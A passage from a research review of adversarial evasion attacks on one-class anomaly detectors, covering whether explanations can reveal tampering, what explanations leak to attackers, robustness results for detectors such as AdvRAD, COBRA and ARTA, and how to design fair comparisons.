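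To test this for one-class detection, Lau and colleagues gave every image a random label and perturbed the image so that the detector would agree with the label. They then trained a new model on the perturbed images and their random labels. Because the object in each image was unrelated to the label, the new model could succeed only by using what the perturbation had changed. For two of the three networks, MobileNetV3 and ResNet18, the new model was almost perfect on further images perturbed in this way when the perturbations were large. For EfficientNetB0, it did no better than chance.

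Lau and colleagues conclude that one-class detectors sometimes learn features that are both vulnerable to attack and useless for the task. Neither a network's size nor its robustness predicted which kind of feature it learned, though three networks are too few to establish a pattern. The perturbations were also very large, up to half of the brightness range. At that size, even models that had been almost perfect did no better than chance on ordinary images, so they may have learned to recognise traces of the attack. The detectors' training data also included known anomalies, which further limits the result.

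They did not test explanations, but their result is a reason not to assume that the explainer is wrong when a heatmap marks background texture. The heatmap may faithfully show a feature that the detector should never have learned.

### Can a changed explanation reveal tampering?

When an evasion attack succeeds, the model reaches its decision in an unusual way, so the explanation may look abnormal even if the input looks ordinary. Easily disturbed explanations make analysts' work harder, but here they would help defenders detect attacks. Two early studies tried this kind of detection on image classifiers.

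Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used SHAP to measure how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributed to each class. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this gave a signature of 640 numbers per image. Normal images of the same class had similar signatures, while a photograph of a car that an attack had caused the classifier to label "cat" had a mixture of car and cat patterns. A second network, trained on normal and attacked signatures, told them apart with an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits. When tested on a type of attack left out of its training data, it had an AUC of 0.965 and 0.973, respectively.

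In *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, Ko and Lim (2021) trained a detector without examples of attacks. For each digit from 0 to 9, they trained an autoencoder on the gradient maps of normal images that the classifier had assigned to that digit. If the autoencoder reconstructs a new image's map badly, the system treats the image as tampered with. This is a one-class anomaly detector whose inputs are explanations. When attacks could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, the average AUC was 0.958 for a single-step attack and 0.994 for two multi-step attacks.

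Ko and Lim compared attacked images only with clean ones. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise can also disturb gradient maps, so Ko and Lim's system might raise false alarms on images that are merely noisy. False alarms matter because most inputs are genuine. Fidel and colleagues report high detection rates for most attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which means 500 false warnings for every 10,000 ordinary images.

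A more recent study concerns one-class detectors directly. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined an autoencoder trained on normal traffic from household devices. The attack changes only the timing of packets so that malicious traffic appears normal. They do not use any explanation method by name, but one of their two tamper detectors relies on the autoencoder's error for each feature, which is effectively a built-in attribution. It computes

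$$S = \frac{\text{reconstruction error in the timing features}}{\text{total reconstruction error}}$$

and gives a warning when $S$ is at least 0.160. Timing takes up 32 of the 235 columns in the autoencoder's input, so an even spread of error would give 0.136. For cameras, $S$ averaged about 0.037 on clean traffic and reached about 0.32 after the attack.

This detector caught 99.7% of 39,058 attacked windows of traffic and gave two false warnings on the same number of clean ones. But it caught only 28% and 24% of the windows for two kinds of attack on a smart light bulb. These two attacks barely affect the average because the detector missed only 111 windows in all, so together they can't have included more than about 150 windows.

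The tests used perturbed data held in memory. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the data as packet recordings and read them back, rounding undid most of the attack, and the anomaly scores returned almost to their original level. Their second tamper detector, an autoencoder that uses only timing, caught 98.6% of attacked windows from such recordings. But most of these windows probably no longer evaded the intrusion detector, so the figure is weak evidence that the tamper detector would catch attacks that do.

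None of the three studies tested an adaptive attack on the tamper detector:

| Study | Model under attack | Tamper detector learns from | Main result | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidel and colleagues | Image classifiers | Normal and attacked signatures | AUC 0.966 and 0.967 | Left to future work |
| Ko and Lim | Digit classifier | Normal gradient maps | AUC 0.958 to 0.994 | Not tested |
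| Bunzel and Siwakoti | One-class autoencoder | Clean traffic, with a focus on timing | 99.7% and 98.6% caught | Left to future work |

This gap is serious because attackers can also evade methods for detecting adversarial inputs, as Carlini and Wagner found in earlier work that Lau and colleagues cite. Fidel and colleagues note that an adaptive attack on their method would be difficult because the SHAP computation has no usable gradient, but missing gradients were also weak protection for DeepAID. Bunzel and Siwakoti concentrate on timing because they know that the attack changes it, and they acknowledge that an attacker could alter other features instead. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose what a gradient map looks like while keeping the prediction the same. To evade Ko and Lim's system, an attacker would have to change the prediction while keeping the map normal-looking,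 which may be harder.

The approach is also difficult to transfer to one-class detectors. A successful evasion raises no alert, so the system would also have to explain every input it accepts as normal. Even then, the explanation might hardly change. In the earlier example with three features, changing one feature by 0.2 ended the alert but did not change the ranking.

If the attacker keeps the alert and changes only its explanation, the input is a real anomaly. A monitor trained on explanations of normal inputs would probably flag the explanation of any anomaly, whether or not it had been attacked. To tell the two apart, the monitor would need explanations of unattacked anomalies for comparison, and it would still flag new kinds of anomaly. Methods that make explanations more stable would further weaken the signal the monitor relies on.

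### What explanations give away

An attacker who sees explanations can find out which features matter to a detector. Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers on explanations in security and point out that legitimate users and attackers read explanations in much the same way, but with opposite intentions. In one study they describe, attackers who used explanations to plan how to poison a malware classifier's training data succeeded up to three times as often as with a method that didn't use explanations. They conclude that limiting attackers' access to explanations requires special measures, and that some published systems expose explanations to adversaries as well as to users and designers.

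Different kinds of explanation leak different information. An explanation that compares an anomaly with a normal reference includes values that would not have raised the alert, which helps anyone trying to avoid one. Explanations by example may show real training records, such as other customers' payments. A list of the top three features without their values reveals less but also helps the analyst less.

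*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model or recover private data. Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. In one experiment, ten queries that returned gradients were enough to build a copy of a digit classifier that was 95% accurate, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. The studies mostly concern supervised models, and the survey leaves out attacks that only manipulate an explanation.

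Oksuz and colleagues argue that the right protection depends on how the attacker obtains the explanation. If a service returns explanations directly to its users, it can withhold them or limit the number of queries. Query limits slow attackers, but some attacks need so few queries that they resemble ordinary use. Other attackers obtain reports that a system produced for someone else. Access control and limits on how long an organisation keeps such reports address this directly, although the survey lists them only as an untested proposal.

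Neither measure stops attackers who generate their own explanations, for instance from a model they have trained to imitate the target. One-class detectors may be especially exposed to this because they learn from normal data. Bunzel and Siwakoti assume an attacker who can collect ordinary device traffic and train a similar detector without any labelled attacks. Such an attacker could generate as many explanations of the copy as they liked, but these would be informative about the target only to the extent that the copy resembled it.

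Adding noise to explanations before releasing them has had mixed results. In one study in the survey, a small perturbation changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, combining clipping, masking and noise reduced leaks about who was in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, and lowered usefulness by no more than 3.3% on average. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no defence works against every kind of attack, and that no family of explanations is always unsafe.

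An intrusion detector's analyst and attacker are normally different people, so the operator can keep detailed explanations inside the security team. A bank's fraud detector is harder to protect, because a customer whose payment it blocks may be entitled to a reason. The bank could give its own analysts the full attribution and the customer a more general one, but a fraudster can still learn from which payments go through.

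## How do explainable detectors compare with unexplained ones under attack?

Defenders and attackers can both use explanations, so a detector that provides them might withstand attacks better or worse than one that doesn't. A post-hoc explanation doesn't change the detector, so the same perturbation evades it with or without the explanation, but a built-in explanation requires a different model, which may be easier or harder to evade.

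### Adding an explanation to the same detector

An experiment in which adding LIME changed the evasion rate for the same perturbations would contain a mistake. However, people may handle the alerts differently. The share of attacked anomalies that nobody deals with is

$$P(\text{missed}) = P(\text{no alert}) + P(\text{alert}) \times P(\text{dismissed} \mid \text{alert}),$$

and a post-hoc explanation can change only the last factor. Suppose that 60 of 100 attacked anomalies evade the detector. Without explanations, analysts wrongly dismiss 10 of the other 40, so the total missed is 70. If good explanations reduce the wrong dismissals to 4, the total drops to 64. If an explanation attack raises them to 20, the total is 80, which is worse than having no explanations. No explanation could bring the total below 60.

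The evasion rate can still change over time if explanations affect which perturbations attackers choose, or if defenders use the explanations to repair the detector, as Han and colleagues did with Kitsune. However, a repaired detector is a different detector, as is a system that automatically acts on its explanations.

### Detectors judged on alerts alone

Most robustness studies measure only detection. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, attacked autoencoders by raising the anomaly scores of normal images and lowering those of anomalies. On handwritten digits, the attack reduced a plain autoencoder's AUC from 96.4% to 5.1%. Adversarial training alone raised the AUC under attack to 35.7%.

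The Principal Latent Space (PrincipaLS) defence relies on a one-class detector needing to represent only normal inputs. The autoencoder's first half turns an image into a grid of vectors. PrincipaLS replaces each vector with a multiple of one learned direction, then describes the grid of multiples using eight learned patterns. This discards most of the perturbation and most of the information about anything abnormal. A detector trained on the digit 8 then rebuilds every attacked digit as an 8, so the other digits still have large reconstruction errors. Combined with adversarial training, PrincipaLS had an AUC of 97.3% on clean digits and 70.6% under attack.

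PrincipaLS did much worse on the industrial photographs of MVTec-AD, with 63.8% on clean images and 24.3% under attack. Lo and colleagues also tried two attacks designed with knowledge of PrincipaLS, and neither did more damage than the ordinary one. This is weak evidence that no better attack exists, because the ordinary attack already used gradients that passed through the defence, and the new attacks added a second goal that competed with changing the score.

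Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, built the detector AdvRAD from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from images. Earlier work used diffusion models to clean attacked images before classifying them. In anomaly detection, however, cleaning strong enough to remove the perturbation also removes the defect. When Cao et al. put a diffusion model in front of an existing detector, CFA, the highest AUC under attack on MVTec-AD was 53.2%, and at that setting the clean AUC fell from 99.2% to 78.7%.

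AdvRAD instead uses a diffusion model to remove both the defect and the adversarial perturbation. It adds noise to the image, reconstructs it with a model trained only on normal images, and scores the image by how much it differs from the reconstruction. The reconstruction repairs the defect even when the image is perturbed, so the difference remains large. On MVTec-AD, AdvRAD had an AUC of 93.9% on clean images and 81.1% under attack, while five undefended detectors fell to between 0% and 2.3%.

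Because AdvRAD adds fresh noise every time, an attack computed for one sample of noise may not work on the next. An adaptive attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many noise samples. On ViSA, another set of industrial photographs, averaging lowered the AUC under attack from 81.3% to 73.9%. For cashews, it fell from 72.4% to 51.2%, which is close to guessing.

Cao and colleagues also offer a certified version that averages scores over noisy copies of the image. In their theorem as written, the average score exceeds the threshold if more than half of the copies score above it. This doesn't follow, because if six copies in ten score 1.1 and four score 0, the average is 0.66, below a threshold of 1. A majority vote would support a guarantee of this kind. Even then, the certificates cover only perturbations of $\ell_2$ length at most 0.2, whereas the main attack allows a length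 of about 3.5 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) presents COBRA, which makes artificial anomalies by severely distorting normal images and discards any that a separate model still classifies as normal. It trains on both clean and attacked images, learning similar representations for versions of the same image and different ones for a normal image and its distorted counterpart. On MVTec-AD, removing the artificial anomalies lowered COBRA's AUC from 89.1% to 57.6% on clean images and from 75.1% to 10.8% under attack.

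The adversarial training that made COBRA more robust also lowered its AUC on clean images. Across ten other image datasets, its AUC averaged 84.1% on clean images and 65.8% under attack. With ordinary training, its clean AUC was 90.7%.

Some of COBRA's figures under attack are too high. For carpets, the AUC rose from 60.7% on clean images to 84.9% under attack, although an attacker could have kept it at 60.7% by leaving the images unchanged. Using the clean figure for carpets lowers the MVTec-AD average under attack from 75.1% to 73.5%. PatchGuard's results had the same problem.

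### Does a built-in explanation make a difference?

These studies evaluated only detection, but many of their detectors could provide a built-in explanation. The table gives AUCs in percent on MVTec-AD under attacks that change each pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. AnoDDPM, an earlier diffusion-based detector, reconstructs each image in a single step here, as AdvRAD does.

| Detector | Tested by | Clean | Attacked | Possible built-in explanation |
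|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Lo and colleagues | 66.7 | 3.2 | Error map |
| PrincipaLS | Lo and colleagues | 63.8 | 24.3 | Error map |
| PatchCore | Mirzaei and colleagues | 99.1 | 7.2 | Map of patch distances |
| AnoDDPM | Cao and colleagues | 83.2 | 35.3 | Error map |
| AdvRAD | Cao and colleagues | 93.9 | 81.1 | Error map |
| COBRA | Mirzaei and colleagues | 89.1 | 75.1 | Nearest training image |

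Four of these detectors can explain an alert with an error map, but their AUCs under attack range from 3.2% to 81.1%. The most informative comparison is between AnoDDPM and AdvRAD, because both are diffusion models. When Cao and colleagues gave AnoDDPM the same scoring method as AdvRAD, both could produce the same kind of map, but AnoDDPM's AUC under attack was only 23.1%. The kind of map therefore can't explain the large remaining gap, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the type of noise.

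Mirzaei and colleagues' ten other datasets allow a rough comparison between a detector with a map and one without. PatchCore, which has a map, had an average AUC of 75.9% on clean images and 3.1% under attack. Deep SVDD, which has no map, had 67.3% and 4.1%. Neither has a defence, and both fail almost completely under attack. The map evidently gave PatchCore no useful protection, but both scores under attack are too close to zero to show a small effect in either direction.

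Adversarial training doesn't easily make such detectors equally robust. On BTAD, a dataset of photographs of three industrial products, it raised CFA's AUC under attack from 15.2% to 26.4% but lowered FastFlow's from 11.7% to 4.9%. Cao and colleagues point out that detectors usually have only normal images to train on, so adversarial training doesn't protect them against attacks on anomalies.

Differences between studies can also be larger than the effect of interest. Mirzaei and colleagues tested PrincipaLS on MVTec-AD and got 63.6% on clean images and 24.4% under attack, almost the same as the original figures from Lo and colleagues. Cao and colleagues got 46.4% and 16.0%, possibly because they used images of 256 by 256 pixels, while Lo and colleagues had shrunk theirs to 32 by 32. Comparing AdvRAD with COBRA across two papers is therefore risky, and the difference between them should not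 be attributed to their explanations.

None of these AUCs measures the explanations. AdvRAD's error map varies a little between runs because of the added noise, and an attack could change COBRA's nearest training image without removing the alert.

### What ARTA's bound covers

Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, connect robustness and explanation more directly, for detectors that monitor several sensors over time. ARTA trains an autoencoder on normal data together with a second network, the mask generator. For a series $X$ with $T$ time steps, the generator produces a mask $M$ with a weight between 0 and 1 for each step. The masked series is

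$$\tilde{X} = X \odot M + (1-M) \odot B,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies values one by one and $B$ is each sensor's average. The generator looks for a sparse mask that raises the anomaly score, and the autoencoder learns to keep the score low on both the original and the masked series. Afterwards, the mask can serve as an explanation that shows which moments the detector is sensitive to.

Their main theorem limits how much a perturbation of up to $\varepsilon$ per value can change the score of the masked series:

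$$|s(\tilde{X}_\delta) - s(\tilde{X})| \le L\,\varepsilon\,\|M\|_1.$$

Here $\tilde{X}_\delta$ is the masked series after the perturbation, and $L$ limits how fast the score can change with the input. In the proof, the averages cancel, so only the perturbation that passes through the mask remains. Its size is at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the mask's weights (with the number of sensors absorbed into $L$).

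The theorem assumes a bounded perturbation, a fixed mask, and a finite $L$. Hojjati and Armanfard limit the network's layers to control $L$, but the score is a squared error, which gets steeper as the error grows. A single $L$ can therefore hold only over a limited range of inputs, and it must be large enough for the most extreme anomaly in that range.

The bound also doesn't apply directly to the alerts. After training, ARTA scores the original series without a mask, which amounts to setting every weight to 1. With 100 time steps and a mask whose weights add up to 5, the theorem limits the change in the masked series' score to $5L\varepsilon$, but the unmasked score can change by up to $100L\varepsilon$.

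The theorem also doesn't limit how far the explanation can change, because it holds the mask fixed, whereas the generator would compute a new mask for the perturbed series. If an attack moved all of a mask's weight from step 10 to step 60, $\|M\|_1$ would stay at 1 and the bound would be the same, even though the explanation now pointed to a different moment. Another of their theorems does allow the mask to change, but it also concerns only the score, and its bound depends on how far the series is from its average and doesn't shrink with the perturbation.

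The formula also makes the masks hard to interpret. A weight of 0 replaces the original value with the average, so a sparse mask replaces most of the series. Hojjati and Armanfard nevertheless describe sparse masks as small, local perturbations. They call the masks "model-faithful" but support this with only a few examples. They acknowledge that the masks show the detector's sensitivity and may not match the true extent of an anomaly.

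The robustness tests of ARTA add random noise, such as extreme values in 1% to 20% of the data, and ARTA's performance declines more slowly than that of three other detectors. These tests provide useful evidence about faulty sensors, but they don't include an evasion attack.

Hojjati and Armanfard ran an experiment that comes close to comparing post-hoc and built-in explanations. Their detector normally computes its score without the mask, so the mask is a post-hoc explanation. They also tried multiplying each reconstruction error by its mask weight, which makes the mask part of the score. This lowered detection performance on eight of ten datasets, left it unchanged on one, and roughly doubled it on the last, which records human activities. Repeating this comparison under evasion attacks would isolate the effect of building in an explanation better than any comparison of unrelated detectors.

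### Changes that the score does not register

The two-sensor PCA detector described earlier assigns zero error to readings in the ratio 3 to 1. If an attacker changes a reading from (6, 2) to (9, 3), the error stays at zero, so the detector raises no alert and gives no explanation. But a controller that relies on the first sensor now receives 9 instead of 6.

The same blind direction exists for anomalies. The readings (9, 2) and (12, 3) both have squared errors of 0.09 and 0.81, so an explanation based on those errors is identical for both. Any explanation computed only from the score or the errors at the input will miss a change that leaves those numbers the same. Explanations that also use the input values can change. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients go from (2.7, −1.8) to (3.6, −2.7). But an analyst would see this only if the original reading had already raised an alert, and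 nothing in the new attribution marks the change as suspicious.

In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) measured how common such blind directions are. They used data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, where separate models predict the condition of parts such as the cooler and the pump. The attacker controls one to four channels and tries to make a model predict a healthier condition than it should without raising an alarm. The goal is therefore to cause a wrong decision rather than to hide an existing anomaly.

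The PCA detector checks the eight directions in which normal data vary least. It had a false-alarm rate of 3.18% and caught 82.8% of random corruptions to single channels. But for 64.7% of the combinations of compromised channels and prediction, an attacker could change the prediction without changing the detector's errors, at least with very small perturbations. When the detector checked all 85 directions, the attacker could not do this for any combination.

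To grade directions that are nearly blind, Chebolu and colleagues define a margin

$$\Gamma = \min_{u^\top b = 1} \|Jb\|,$$

where $b$ is the attacker's change, $u$ is the gradient of the prediction, and $J$ contains the first derivatives of the detector's errors, in standardised units. The margin is the least change in the errors that the attacker must cause for each unit of harm. For one pair of channels, it was about 450 times larger for the cooler prediction than for the accumulator prediction, although the detector was the same.

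Larger attacks along these directions were less reliable but still effective. Attacks based on the margin caused new, falsely reassuring predictions in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, depending on how the data were split, though some of these also raised alarms. Attacks designed only to evade the detector caused such predictions in 5.1% to 7.3% of cases. Attacks that targeted only the prediction set off the alarm at least 94.8% of the time.

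Two neural detectors, GDN and TranAD, had no exact blind direction, but attacks still succeeded against 24 to 39 configurations in each split. Chebolu and colleagues didn't test explanations, but their results suggest that the way to fix a blind spot is to check more of the data. In an experiment with crop records, six of the 31 possible sets of compromised sources were blind, and adding a direct check on one source, the planted area, removed all six.

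### Designing a fair comparison

A comparison of detectors with and without built-in explanations should use two that are otherwise as similar as possible, with the same training data, the same robust training and similar accuracy on clean inputs. FCDD and a similar detector without an explanation map would be a reasonable starting pair, since their accuracy was close. Each detector should be trained several times, because an advantage smaller than the variation between training runs would mean little.

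Both detectors should also be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because AUC alone does not show how many anomalies evade detection. Suppose normal inputs score 1, anomalies score 10, the threshold is 5, and an attacker can change any score by 4.6. If the attacker raises the normal scores to 5.6 and lowers the anomaly scores to 5.4, the AUC falls to 0%. Every anomaly still raises an alert, so the attack causes only false alarms. An intruder who can perturb only the anomalies would leave the AUC at 100%. Studies should therefore report evasions and false alarms separately, at a fixed threshold.

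Researchers should attack both detectors with the same perturbation budget, but design an adaptive attack for each that accounts for any randomness or explanation used in its decision. They should then run a separate attack on the explanations and count every attacked anomaly, including those that no longer raise an alert.

The five studies discussed here meet some of these conditions in their main results:

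| Study | Same data and budget | Similar clean accuracy | Fixed false-alarm rate | Attack adapted to the defence | Explanations attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues | Yes | Roughly, for defences of one autoencoder | No | Yes | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly, with strong general attacks | No |
| Hojjati and Armanfard | Same noise, no attack | No | No | No | No |
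| Chebolu and colleagues | Yes | Not the aim | Threshold set on validation data | Yes | No |

The AUCs in the first three studies include every attacked test image. Chebolu and colleagues count only cases that the detector accepted and the other model predicted correctly before the attack, which suits their question about new errors. Among the studies that did attack explanations, the DeepAID experiments did not report how many alerts remained after the attack, and PatchGuard had no matching version without a map.

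Comparing detectors with and without post-hoc explanations requires analysts rather than a second detector. Researchers could randomly assign analysts to see the same alerts with or without explanations, and record how often they dismiss a real anomaly, how often they pursue a false alarm, and how long they take. The alerts should include ordinary anomalies, anomalies with attacked explanations, and normal inputs that an attacker has made look anomalous. A third group could see explanations from unrelated alerts, to test whether analysts use the content or trust an alert more just because it comes with an explanation.

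Such a study would need about 250 independent decisions in each group to detect an improvement from 75% to 85% correct decisions, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Decisions by the same analyst are not independent, so the real number would be higher. The researchers would also need to analyse the attacked alerts separately, because explanations might help with ordinary alerts and still mislead analysts about attacked ones.
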